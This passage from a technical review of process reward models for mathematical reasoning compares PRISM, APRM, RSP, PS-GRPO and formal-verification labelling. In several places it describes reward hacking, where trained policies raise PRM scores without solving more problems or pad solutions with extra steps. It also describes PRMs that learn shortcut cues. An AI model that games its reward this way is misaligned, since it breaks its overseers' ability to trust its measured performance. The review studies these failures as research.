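One published failure is an example of such a solution. The problem gives three neighbouring angles in the ratio 2:3:4, with an angle of 84° between the bisectors of the outer two, and asks for the smallest angle. The policy's first three steps restate the ratio, describe what the bisectors do and propose setting up an equation. These steps are all correct, but the next one, the only step that calculates anything, takes 2/9 of 84° and gives 18.66°. The bisectors enclose only six of the nine parts, so the right answer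 is 28°. Averaging the step scores would hide most of this error.

### Using the PRM only to mark down right answers

The team then looked for a part of the PRM's output that stayed reliable during training. Its ability to choose among solutions hardly changed, and neither did its ability to spot errors through a sudden fall in score from one step to the next. They therefore measured the largest relative fall between neighbouring steps:

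δ = max over j of (r_j − r_(j+1)) / r_j

PS-GRPO gives a reward of 0 to a solution with a wrong answer. A solution with a right answer gets 1 if δ, the largest relative drop in score from one step to the next, is below 0.3, and 0.5 otherwise. For example, if the steps of a solution with a right answer score 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.85, the largest drop is 33%, from 0.90 to 0.60, so the reward is 0.5.

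Wrong answers always get 0, so a response of one harmless sentence earns nothing, and no step score can lift a wrong solution above a right one. The penalty applies to solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In one of the paper's examples, the policy guesses that a triangle's perimeter equals a length given in the figure and happens to be right.

Some cues could still be rewarded, though. A one-step solution has no fall between steps, and neither does one whose scores are all equally low. Scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.36 also avoid the penalty, because no single fall reaches 30%. The team tested error-spotting by measuring how often solutions with a sudden fall ended in a wrong answer, but the penalty applies only to solutions with right answers, so the test doesn't show how many of the penalised solutions contain an error.

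PS-GRPO raised URSA-8B's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 54.7% to 58.2%. The paper reports this as a relative gain of 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for plain GRPO, so the PRM contributed about two percentage points. The settings in the main results were the best of six tried on these same benchmarks, so the true gain may be a little smaller. When right answers with a sudden fall in PRM score got a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, the average was 56.3%, about the same as with plain GRPO. The PRM seems to help as long as a fall in its scores can't cancel the reward for a right answer.

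The training problems were also better suited to the policy than those in the AIME experiment. Before reinforcement learning, the team had the policy, URSA-8B, try about 20,000 problems eight times each and dropped those it always or never solved, which left about 15,000.

### Step scores for groups with no right answer

Plain GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every solution is wrong, because identical rewards give every solution an advantage of zero. *VeriGate* (2026) uses PRM scores only for these groups, and uses the final-answer reward when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

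This rule would have offered little protection in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment. Most groups there probably contained no right answer, so the policy would still have trained mostly on PRM scores. A stronger policy produces more groups with right answers, and training on those groups keeps moving it back towards solving the problem.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the same rule with several PRMs, including its own, RSP. For each step, RSP estimates the probability α that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability β that it repairs a broken one. The probability that the solution is valid after step t is then

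p_t = p_(t−1) × (1 − α_t) + (1 − p_(t−1)) × β_t

Suppose the ticket solution opens with 4 × 8 = 36 and α is 0.9, so p falls from 1 to 0.1. If the next line corrects the product to 32, with β = 0.8 and α = 0.05, p rises to 0.82. Conditional Reward Modeling has no β, so its score could not recover. RSP is trained on human step labels from PRM800K and, for other solutions, on outcome labels alone.

The researchers trained policies on 8,000 problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The last column below averages the five benchmarks other than AIME.

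| Training reward | All six (%) | AIME (%) | Other five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.2 | 23.3 | 66.3 |
| Final answers only | 63.0 | 23.3 | 70.9 |
| With a PRM trained on step labels alone | 59.0 | 16.7 | 67.4 |
| With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 63.3 | 31.1 | 69.7 |
| With RSP | 65.4 | 38.9 | 70.7 |

RSP improved on final-answer rewards only on AIME, one of six benchmarks. A gain there is plausible because AIME problems are hard and the PRM is used only on problems the policy fails to solve. But AIME is so small that a few problems could account for much of the difference. The PRM trained on step labels alone hurt performance, even though training used its scores only for groups without a right answer.

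RSP's ablations also suggest that a fixed test can miss weaknesses that matter in training. A version trained only on outcome labels nearly matched the full version at best-of-N selection (74.2% against 74.4%) but was worse at finding errors on ProcessBench (56.2 against 65.8). The policy trained with it averaged 61.6%, compared with 65.4% for the full version and 63.0% for final-answer rewards alone.

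## Training on valid and invalid steps that share the same beginning

Policies trained with the smaller Skywork PRM raised their scores without getting more answers right, which was possible because the PRM scored flawed solutions highly. Agrawal and colleagues try to prevent this with PRISM (Precision Ranking for Improved Step Modeling), which trains an existing PRM further on pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair continue the same prefix, and the PRM learns to score the valid one higher.

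### Too many correct steps

The method starts from an imbalance in PRM800K, where 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are, because one incorrect step makes the whole solution incorrect.

The imbalance is probably worse than it appears from the 73.1% figure. Lightman and colleagues mostly stopped labelling a solution at its first negative step, so a solution usually has at most one negative label among about ten. Negative labels therefore make up only about a tenth of all labels, and most of the steps outside the 73.1% must be neutral.

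A PRM trained with cross-entropy learns this imbalance. If nine out of ten training steps are valid and the text of a step gives no evidence either way, a score of 0.9 has the lowest expected loss. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PRM then rejects a step only if there is strong evidence against it, so it accepts any step that looks plausible.

The PRM that Agrawal and colleagues mainly work with, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, wasn't trained on PRM800K. But Zhang and colleagues deleted all steps after the first wrong one when they prepared its Monte Carlo labels, which produces a similar imbalance. AMD's *Athena-PRM* also found the imbalance in PRM800K and in its own synthetic data. It used a simpler remedy, repeating the negative examples more often during training, and reports that this helped.

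### Comparing two steps after the same prefix

In the ticket problem, a pair could consist of 4 × 8 = 32 and 4 × 8 = 36, both as the first line. The loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

where r⁺ is the score of the valid step, r⁻ is the score of the invalid one, and σ is the sigmoid function. Only the difference between the scores matters. The table compares this loss with cross-entropy for two pairs that Agrawal and colleagues use as examples:

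| Score of the valid step | Score of the invalid step | Cross-entropy | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.77 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.51 | 0.72 |

Cross-entropy is lower for the second pair, even though its invalid step scores higher than its valid one, because most of the first pair's loss comes from the invalid step's high score of 0.80. The pairwise loss is lower for the first pair, where the valid step scores higher.

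Agrawal and colleagues justify this choice with a standard result about reinforcement learning that penalises a policy for drifting from its starting point. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the starting odds of choosing the valid step over the invalid one by exp((r⁺ − r⁻)/τ), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the valid and invalid steps and τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, a gap of 0.05 multiplies the odds by 1.65, whether the scores are 0.85 and 0.80 or 0.10 and 0.05. *o1-Coder* (2024), a project on programming problems, had already used the same loss to compare steps to which a tree search assigned higher and lower values.

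Valid and invalid steps that share a beginning have the same problem, earlier text and step number. If a PRM subtracts 0.1 from the score of every step after the fifth, both scores in a pair after that point fall by 0.1 and the loss doesn't change. Training on these pairs therefore can't teach the PRM this cue, or remove it if the PRM has already learned it. The cue still affects best-of-N selection, which compares solutions with different beginnings and lengths.

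The two steps can still differ in length and wording. If the invalid steps in the pairs tend to be shorter, a PRM can lower its loss by giving lower scores to short steps.

### Later steps as negatives

The researchers got about 26,000 pairs from human labels. Most of these pairs probably come from an early phase of PRM800K, about 5% of the labels, in which labellers judged several alternatives for each step. In the main phase, they judged one finished solution at a time, which rarely gives two versions of the same step.

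To get more pairs, Agrawal and colleagues use a later step from the same solution as the invalid one, a method they call temporal lookahead. After the line 4 × 8 = 32, the valid step would be 50 − 32 = 18, and the invalid one could be "the answer is 18". The later step fits the problem and may well be true, so the PRM should have to judge whether it belongs at this point. Agrawal and colleagues expected steps from other problems to be too easy to reject. Adding the lookahead pairs brings the total to about 220,000.

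The last part of the method is a curriculum that orders the training data from easy to hard. The researchers compute the gap r⁺ − r⁻ for every pair and discard the pairs where it is negative. Training begins with gaps of 0.5 to 1 and moves down in three further rounds to gaps of 0.1 to 0.2. These rounds use only 12,000 of the original pairs and 132,000 of the enlarged set.

The discarded pairs include every one in which the PRM scores the invalid step above the valid one, which are the mistakes PRISM is supposed to correct. Agrawal and colleagues leave these pairs out because they consider them too difficult to learn from reliably. The counts also suggest that the later steps may not be very hard negatives. If this filter explains the whole reduction, 46% of the original pairs had a gap of at least 0.1, compared with 62% of the added ones. In that case, the PRM was already better at rejecting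 later steps than at rejecting steps people had marked as wrong.

### A limit on best-of-N selection

Agrawal and colleagues give a mathematical reason for concentrating on false positives. Suppose a reward model only accepts or rejects whole solutions. A share p of the sampled solutions is correct, and the model accepts all of these. It also accepts a share α of the wrong ones. Among all samples, the share that is correct and accepted is p, and the share that is wrong and accepted is (1 − p)α. When N is large, there is almost always at least one accepted solution, and the model can't tell the accepted ones apart. The chance of picking a correct one therefore approaches

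p / (p + (1 − p)α)

With p = 0.3, the limit is 0.38 when α = 0.70 and 0.48 when α = 0.47. Drawing more samples can't get past this limit. If the model instead rejects some correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, the limit is 1, though reaching it takes more samples. The researchers conclude that false negatives only slow the search.

That conclusion holds only when α is zero. If the model rejects a share β of the correct solutions and accepts some wrong ones, p(1 − β) replaces p in both places where p stands alone. PRISM raises β from 0.04 to 0.13 on PRMBench, and with these values the limit rises from 0.37 to 0.44, a gain of seven points instead of ten.

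The rates of 0.70 and 0.47 are also per step, while α in the formula applies to whole solutions. Suppose every solution has ten steps, each wrong solution contains one invalid step, the model accepts a solution only if it accepts every step, and its errors are independent. The unchanged PRM then accepts 62% of the correct solutions and 45% of the wrong ones, while PRISM accepts 26% and 14%. The limits are still 0.37 and 0.44, but PRISM now rejects all eight candidates 22% of the time, so best-of-8 accuracy would rise only from 37% to 41%.

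A lower false positive rate doesn't guarantee better best-of-N selection, which picks the solution with the highest score. If a PRM's solution scores all fell by 0.2, it would accept fewer wrong solutions at a cut-off of 0.5, but it would still pick the same solution.

### Fewer false positives, and fewer valid steps accepted

On PRMBench, PRISM lowered the false positive rate of Qwen's PRM from 69.3% to 47.1%. The last column of the table repeats the earlier bell-curve estimate of how many standard deviations separate the scores of valid and invalid steps.

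| Training | Invalid steps accepted (%) | Valid steps accepted (%) | PRMScore | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 69.3 | 95.4 | 65.5 | 1.18 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 pairs | 61.1 | 92.4 | 67.0 | 1.15 |
| The same with the curriculum | 60.6 | 92.8 | 67.3 | 1.19 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0 | 94.0 | 65.6 | 1.11 |
| PRISM (pairwise, 132,000 pairs, curriculum) | 47.1 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 1.21 |

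The distance hardly changes, so PRISM seems mostly to make the PRM stricter, not much better at telling valid steps from invalid ones. A stricter cut-off for the unchanged PRM would do nearly the same. With a cut-off that accepted only 47.1% of the invalid steps, the unchanged PRM would still accept about 86.5% of the valid ones, and its PRMScore would also be close to 68. Agrawal and colleagues plot the two error rates over many cut-offs and describe PRISM's trade-off as better, which may be true, but they give no figures for it. For ReasonEval-7B, the other PRM they retrained, the estimated distance fell from 0.90 to 0.80 while its PRMScore rose from 60.0 to 62.3.

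The cross-entropy result casts doubt on the diagnosis that imbalance is the main reason for the PRM's leniency. The pairs contain as many invalid steps as valid ones, so if the diagnosis were right, training on them should have made the PRM much stricter with either loss. With cross-entropy, it accepted only two percentage points fewer of the invalid steps. The curriculum made little difference on the 12,000 pairs, and the researchers didn't test the larger set without it.

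The results by error type also look like the effect of a stricter cut-off. By the final round, scores had risen from 55.0 to 66.0 for circular reasoning, from 57.7 to 62.4 for missing conditions, and from 49.1 to 53.5 for redundant steps, the three categories in which Qwen's PRM had rejected the fewest invalid steps. The score fell from 78.5 to 75.6 for confident false claims, the category in which Qwen's PRM had rejected the most. The average for the soundness group, which covers false statements and contradictions, was 71.0 both before training and after the final round.

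ProcessBench shows a similar trade-off. The table gives the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM located the first error, followed by the share of flawless solutions in which it found none.

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 71.0 / 96.4 | 67.0 / 91.1 | 54.6 / 85.5 |
| After three rounds of PRISM | 73.4 / 93.8 | 72.6 / 82.0 | 58.5 / 72.6 |

PRISM found more errors but raised many more false alarms, especially on olympiad problems. The average F1 score over all four subsets fell from about 73 to about 72. PRISM therefore improves F1 only on PRMBench, not on both benchmarks as the abstract claims.

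### Search and policy training

Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 33% in best-of-N selection and up to 22% in guided beam search. The problems came from MATH500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. The best-of-N gains were largest for solutions by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which the researchers chose because its style differs from the Qwen models'.

These gains are better evidence than the false positive rate, since a change of cut-off alone couldn't produce them so easily, but they are still hard to assess. The results appear mostly as plots, and the MATH500 tests use just 100 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of up to five points. The procedure also differs from the one in the mathematical argument. It adds up the scores of all solutions that reach each answer and picks the answer with the highest total, which amounts to a majority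 vote weighted by the PRM. Lowering all scores by the same amount can change the winner, so some of the gain could again come from strictness.

The policy-training experiment compares PRISM with the unchanged Qwen PRM as the reward for a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy:

| Benchmark | Unchanged PRM (%) | PRISM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.2 | 42.5 |
| MATH500 | 14.2 | 15.8 |
| AMC | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Minerva Math | 6.3 | 5.9 |
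| OlympiadBench | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AIME | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The GSM8K gain is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The AMC gain is about five problems if the set has its usual 83. But all the accuracies are low. The policy trained with PRISM averages 17% on GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, while a 1B Llama model without a reward model averaged 24.8% on the same four sets in the Salesforce tests. Prompts and scoring may differ between the two studies. Agrawal and colleagues don't report the policy's accuracy before training, so it's unclear whether PRISM improved the policy or only harmed it less than the unchanged PRM did.

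### Do later steps teach a new cue?

A step from later in a solution can still be a valid continuation when it appears early. The labelling instructions for PRM800K require a step to be correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and to contain only computations that are easy to verify. Jumping from a quadratic equation straight to its final root, an example from Agrawal and colleagues, could fail this test. But "the answer is 18" right after 4 × 8 = 32 skips only one subtraction, and a labeller might well accept it. Independent steps are a clearer case. If a solution computes a = 2 · 3 and then b = 5 − 1, starting with b is just as valid, as in the harmless reorderings in *EST-PRM*, but PRISM would count it as a mistake.

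The way the pairs are constructed also creates a shortcut. In a ten-step solution, the first step can appear in nine pairs, always as the valid step, and the last step can appear in nine pairs, always as the invalid one. A PRM could therefore get all the added pairs right by preferring the step that sounds closer to the beginning of a solution, without checking whether it follows from the prefix. Phrases such as "therefore, the answer is" would be enough to identify many of the negatives, and sharing a prefix does not remove this cue because it is in the step itself.

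A PRM with this cue would tend to give low scores to answer lines and to solutions that skip easy steps. In reinforcement learning, it might train a policy to write long derivations that delay the answer. The cue could explain the extra false alarms on olympiad solutions, but a stricter cut-off would also explain them. Adding pairs whose invalid step repeats an earlier step would break the pattern, but would also teach the PRM to reject valid restatements.

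Agrawal and colleagues don't report testing PRISM on solutions whose length, order or style they changed. The nearest evidence comes from PRMBench's correct solutions by QwQ, which take different routes to an answer. The score on these fell only from 99.7 to 98.7, so PRISM doesn't generally reject unfamiliar solutions. But the steps in those solutions are in their natural order, so the result can't show how the PRM treats a valid step that comes early.

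A program can check that a negative step is really invalid in domains where it can decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, build chains of logical inferences and verify each step with a symbolic prover. They then put an error into one step and recompute the later ones. For most types of error, they use the prover to discard examples whose altered conclusion still follows from the original prefix. They also translate the correct and flawed chains into prose with the same background and names, which keeps differences in wording smaller than in PRISM's pairs.

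Chi and Wang's data still contains some negatives like PRISM's. In one example, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the flawed chain is the correct chain without its fourth step, and it reaches the same true conclusion. The prover's test would probably have discarded this example, but they check for such errors differently, using the order in which facts depend on each other. Missing steps make up 4.3% of their 20,000 training examples, whereas about nine tenths of PRISM's pairs come from later steps.

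Training on this data with a pairwise loss raised average best-of-8 accuracy on seven logic benchmarks from 52.8% to 59.1% for a PRM built on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 56.7% to 61.5% for one built on Qwen2.5-7B. Chi and Wang report 57.4% for a majority vote among Llama's answers, but their figures for the seven benchmarks average 60.9%, which would put the vote ahead of the PRM. At least one reported figure must be wrong, because on one benchmark the vote's accuracy is higher than the share of problems for which any of the eight answers is right. On ProcessBench, the Llama PRM's F1 score rose from 4.1 to 19.2, still below the 31.5 of Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, so verified errors in artificial logic problems have so far been of little use for judging mathematics.

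## Training against a generator of subtle errors

PRISM's pairs and Chi and Wang's verified errors are fixed before training starts, so a PRM can lower its loss by learning whatever features distinguish the invalid steps in that collection. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) present APRM, which replaces the collection with a second language model, the generator. The generator keeps writing new errors while the PRM learns to catch them.

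### The two players and their rewards

The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution in the MATH training set and rewrites it to make it wrong. The PRM reads the problem, the earlier steps and the rewritten step, and accepts or rejects it. Both models start as Llama-3.1-8B. Training alternates between them, updating one for five gradient steps while the other stays frozen.

The PRM gets +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a mistaken one. The generator gets +1 when the PRM accepts a wrong step, 0 when the PRM rejects it, and −1 when the rewritten step is still correct. If the original line in the ticket solution is "four tickets at 8 dollars cost 4 × 8 = 32 dollars", one round could look like this:

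| Rewritten calculation | Truth | PRM's verdict | Generator's reward | PRM's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 8 = 36 | wrong | reject | 0 | +1 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | wrong | accept | +1 | −1 |
| 8 × 4 = 32 | correct | accept | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the PRM accepts 4 + 8 = 12 in 80% of cases, because the sum is right and it doesn't check whether the problem calls for addition. The generator's expected reward for that line is then 0.8, and the PRM's is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. Training makes the generator write more lines like it, and the next updates make the PRM accept them less often. Once the acceptance rate falls to 30%, the generator's expected reward is 0.3, and a different error may have a higher one.

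In the paper's example, a die changes after the first roll, and the problem is to find the probability of rolling a 2 on the second. After 500 training steps, the generator miscounts the odd faces. After 3,000, it correctly finds the probability in each case, 2/6 and 1/6, but averages them as if the cases were equally likely, which gives 1/4 instead of 2/9.

### What the equilibrium proof covers

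A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Juneja and colleagues prove that their game has one, using a standard theorem for players who choose probabilities over a finite set of outputs. They note in a footnote that the proof doesn't guarantee that some setting of the networks' weights reaches the equilibrium, and they don't claim to find it.

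The APRM paper also states that training converges at a linear rate, meaning that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor at each step. It argues that penalties on each player's strategy make that player's own objective strongly concave, so the game has a single equilibrium to which training converges. This doesn't follow in general, because two players who gain by making the same choice can have several equilibria even with small penalties. APRM's players mostly have opposed interests, which helps, but the proof doesn't use this.

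In games like this, ordinary gradient steps can circle around the equilibrium, as each player keeps responding to the other's last move. APRM uses an update that corrects for the previous gradient:

z_(t+1) = z_t − η(2F(z_t) − F(z_(t−1)))

Here, z contains the weights of both models, F contains their gradients, and η is the learning rate. Without this update, average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 79.2% for solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI.

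### What stops the generator from repeating one error

The generator could learn to repeat one error that works. To discourage this, Juneja and colleagues penalise it for drifting from its starting point and reward it for varied output, giving the penalty and the reward a weight of 0.01 each. They prove that the generator's best strategy then gives every possible output a probability above zero, and conclude that it can't collapse onto a single error.

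But that probability can be tiny. Under their formula, an output whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's has its relative odds multiplied by exp(0.1 / 0.02), or about 148. A difference of 0.2 multiplies them by about 22,000. The proof is therefore compatible with a generator whose output is almost all one kind of error.

The PRM is probably a better safeguard against repeated errors than the reward for varied output, because the generator is no longer rewarded for an error once the PRM detects it. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct lines from MATH, and the other half are errors from the current generator and earlier versions of it. The older errors keep the generator from returning to errors that the PRM no longer detects. The reward for varied output does matter, since removing it lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 80.9%, but the paper doesn't measure how varied the errors were.

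The same small weights could make the PRM's scores less informative. If the evidence suggests that a step is 60% likely to be valid, accepting it earns 0.2 on average and rejecting it −0.2, so the best strategy is to accept it almost every time, whereas cross-entropy training would give it a score of 0.6. APRM's rewards therefore push scores towards 0 and 1, which leaves fewer differences between scores for ranking solutions.

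### Checking that a rewritten step is wrong

A program compares each rewritten step with the original. The new step must be between half and twice as long, similar but not identical in meaning according to a small language model, and different in at most about a third of its text. The program then tests whether the two steps are algebraically equivalent and give the same numbers, and checks for illegal operations, unmet conditions of theorems, inconsistent units and changes in what the symbols stand for. As printed, the rule seems to require every test to find a fault. That would exclude an error like 4 × 8 = 36, whose units are fine, so the code presumably requires fewer faults.

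A larger problem is that several tests check whether a step differs from the original, but a different step can still be valid. "Two tickets at 8 dollars cost 2 × 8 = 16 dollars" is a valid start for someone adding up the tickets in pairs, even though it gives a different number from the original step. If such a line passes the filters, the PRM learns to reject it. PRISM's use of later steps as negatives has a similar flaw. The paper doesn't report checking these labels by hand.

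Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, ran an earlier game of this kind with a different test. A language model continues several times from the original step and from the rewritten one. The pair enters training only if at least 75% of the continuations from the original step reach the right answer and none from the rewritten step do. Like Monte Carlo labelling, this test judges a step by whether the solution reaches the right answer, so it excludes errors that later cancel out. The line 4 × 8 = 36 would fail the test if a single continuation corrected it.

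### Accuracy with four solvers

To test APRM, the researchers had a language model (the solver) write solutions step by step while the PRM judged up to five attempts at each step. They compared it with Tree of Thoughts, a search method that needs no trained PRM, and with PRMs they rebuilt on Llama-3.1-8B. The strongest of these was ReST-MCTS, which gets its training data from a tree search. The table averages the results for the four solvers, two GPT-OSS models and two Google Gemma-3 models.

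| Benchmark | Tree of Thoughts | ReST-MCTS | APRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 85.2 | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| JEEBench | 62.7 | 64.6 | 67.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 74.0 | 73.4 | 78.6 |
| AIME25 | 82.3 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| AMC | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| Average | 71.5 | 73.0 | 75.3 |

APRM beats ReST-MCTS by 2.3 points on average, not the 3.4 that the paper reports. On JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, the gain is about 3.1 points, not the reported 5.3. The largest gain is 5.2 points, on OlympiadBench. APRM is slightly behind on MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data.

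Other figures in the paper are also unreliable. In the published averages for Gemma-3-27B, APRM is 12.6 points ahead of ReST-MCTS, but the largest gap on any single benchmark is 6.4 points, so no weighted average could produce a gap that large. The AIME25 and AMC headings are probably swapped. For the methods without a trained PRM, every accuracy under AIME25 matches a whole number of problems out of 83, the usual size of the AMC set, and every accuracy under AMC matches a whole number out of 30, the size of AIME.

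APRM also did better as a reward in reinforcement learning. With GRPO, Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH500, compared with 83.0% for ReST-MCTS and 80.0% for final-answer rewards alone. On JEEBench, the figures were 58.6%, 51.6% and 48.2%. The reward was the sum of the step scores, which gives the model an incentive to add unnecessary steps, and the paper doesn't report how long the solutions became.

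### New kinds of error and other subjects

Juneja and colleagues say that APRM generalises to new errors, but they don't test it on a type of error left out of training. In their failure cases, the PRM accepted one solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose terms don't alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality where the function isn't concave. PRMs also often fail to detect missing conditions on PRMBench. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely writes such errors, perhaps because the model is too small.

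SciBench extends the tests to other subjects with university textbook problems, mostly in physics and chemistry. APRM beat ReST-MCTS by 1.2 to 1.7 points with each solver. With Gemma-3-12B, however, it scored 43.2%, below Tree of Thoughts at 47.6%. APRM's gain over ReST-MCTS with that solver is also oddly regular, at 3% to 4% of the ReST-MCTS score in all ten parts of the benchmark.

The paper's example of transfer to chemistry is doubtful as well. The PRM supposedly caught a solver that hadn't converted centimetres to metres, but the pressures in the printed solution already include the conversion. Either the printed solution is the corrected one, or the PRM raised a false alarm.

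### Fixed errors compared with changing ones

A fair test would train the same PRM on errors from a fixed generator, with the same number of examples. APRM's nearest baseline, labelled only "Hard Neg.", presumably uses a fixed set of difficult errors. It averaged 80.0% with GPT-OSS-120B and 76.2% with Gemma-3-27B, compared with 83.3% and 81.8% for APRM. The comparison with a PRM trained on PRM800K is less useful because that PRM's accuracies with GPT-OSS-20B on the five benchmarks are exactly 80, 55, 70, 80 and 45%, which look more like estimates than measurements.

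Another baseline adapts the method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), which was designed for reward models that score whole answers. An attacker searches for responses that one reward model scores highly and another does not, and the researchers add about 1,000 of them to the training data. The attack stopped working after two rounds. Juneja and colleagues' version reached 59.9% with Gemma-3-27B, far below the 77.8% of Tree of Thoughts, so they may not have tuned it well for scoring individual steps.

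Chen and colleagues show more clearly what each round adds, although their critic writes a short explanation and isn't a step classifier. After training on a fixed set from PRM800K, the critic averaged 70.8% on balanced sets of valid and invalid steps from ProcessBench. One round of the game raised this to 76.8% and a second to 77.7%, so most of the gain came from the first batch of new errors.

The second round helped only when the generator and critic were well matched. The updated generator won just 13.2% of the time against the updated critic, and training on that data lowered accuracy to 72.0%. It won 32.5% of the time against the original critic, and training on data from that pairing gave 77.7% accuracy.

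### Which cues the game can remove

As in PRISM's pairs, the wrong step shares its prefix and step number with the correct one, so the PRM can't use position as a cue. Length is less tightly controlled, but the generator, unlike a fixed set of errors, can adjust when the PRM relies on it. If the PRM starts to reject long lines, the generator gets more reward for short wrong lines and writes more of them until length no longer predicts the label.

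Training against a generator works only for cues that the generator can avoid. The correct lines come from people and the wrong ones from a Llama model, so the PRM can lower its loss by recognising Llama's prose. The penalty for drifting from the starting point also makes the generator less likely to lose that style. As with PRMBench's planted errors, the obvious control is to have the same model paraphrase correct lines too, but the paper doesn't describe such a control.

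The PRM can also still use the final answer as a cue. When the generator changes the last line from "the answer is 18" to "the answer is 28", it makes the step invalid and the answer wrong. The steps before a rewritten line are always correct, so the training data never includes a right answer after an earlier error. A generator could write 50 − 34 = 18, which is false but has the right result. However, a program that compares only results would count that line as correct and deduct a point from the generator.

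### Errors checked by formal tools

Formal tools can label the mistakes language models make when trying to solve a problem, so nobody has to write errors on purpose. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B wrote logic solutions and formal proofs, and the automatic solver Z3 and the proof assistant Isabelle checked each step. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues then trained step classifiers on 40,000 such steps, half of them wrong.

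Suppose a problem says that A implies B, B implies C, and A is true. C follows, but a step that derives it from B and "A implies B" is invalid, because those two facts could be true while C is false. Z3 rejects this step even though its conclusion is right, whereas Monte Carlo labelling would probably accept it. The same models wrote both the valid and invalid steps, so authorship is also a much weaker cue than in APRM.

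This training raised AUROC on ProcessBench, which is in ordinary language, from 67.4 to 77.3 for Llama and from 75.9 to 85.8 for Qwen. Best-of-7 accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose by only 1.7 points for Llama and 1.4 for Qwen.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to ordinary mathematical proofs, which have no final answer for a model to follow. Claude models wrote each step in prose, paired with a version for the proof assistant Lean. The first step that fails in Lean, and every step after it, counts as wrong. The dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps.

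The researchers found two shortcut cues in their own data. In an earlier version of the procedure, 55.2% of the wrong proofs had a failing step containing words that pointed out the error, such as "unjustified" or "does not follow". Generating the proofs without feedback from Lean cut this to 2.3%, and a filter removed the rest.

The source of the theorem was also a cue. About 75% of the proofs from one large collection were wrong, compared with 6% from another, so guessing by source alone would be right for 85% of all proofs. The researchers balanced right and wrong proofs within each source by repeating the rarer kind. For the second collection, this means using each wrong proof about 17 times, which could encourage memorisation.

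The labels remain noisy because a correct idea can fail in Lean if the formal code is bad. The researchers removed the error classes in which this was most common, but in the two largest remaining classes, a Claude model judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound.

Their verifier writes out its reasoning, so it isn't a step classifier either. They trained one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on this data and another on PRM800K, with the same number of updates. The first did better on four of five benchmarks, including PRMBench, where it located the first error in 47.4% of cases, compared with 43.3% for the other. On ProcessBench, it scored 74.9, barely above the untrained model's 74.3, while the PRM800K model scored 83.0. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this gap comes mostly from labelling rules, since Lean rejects true but unjustified steps that ProcessBench often accepts, but they haven't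 tested this.
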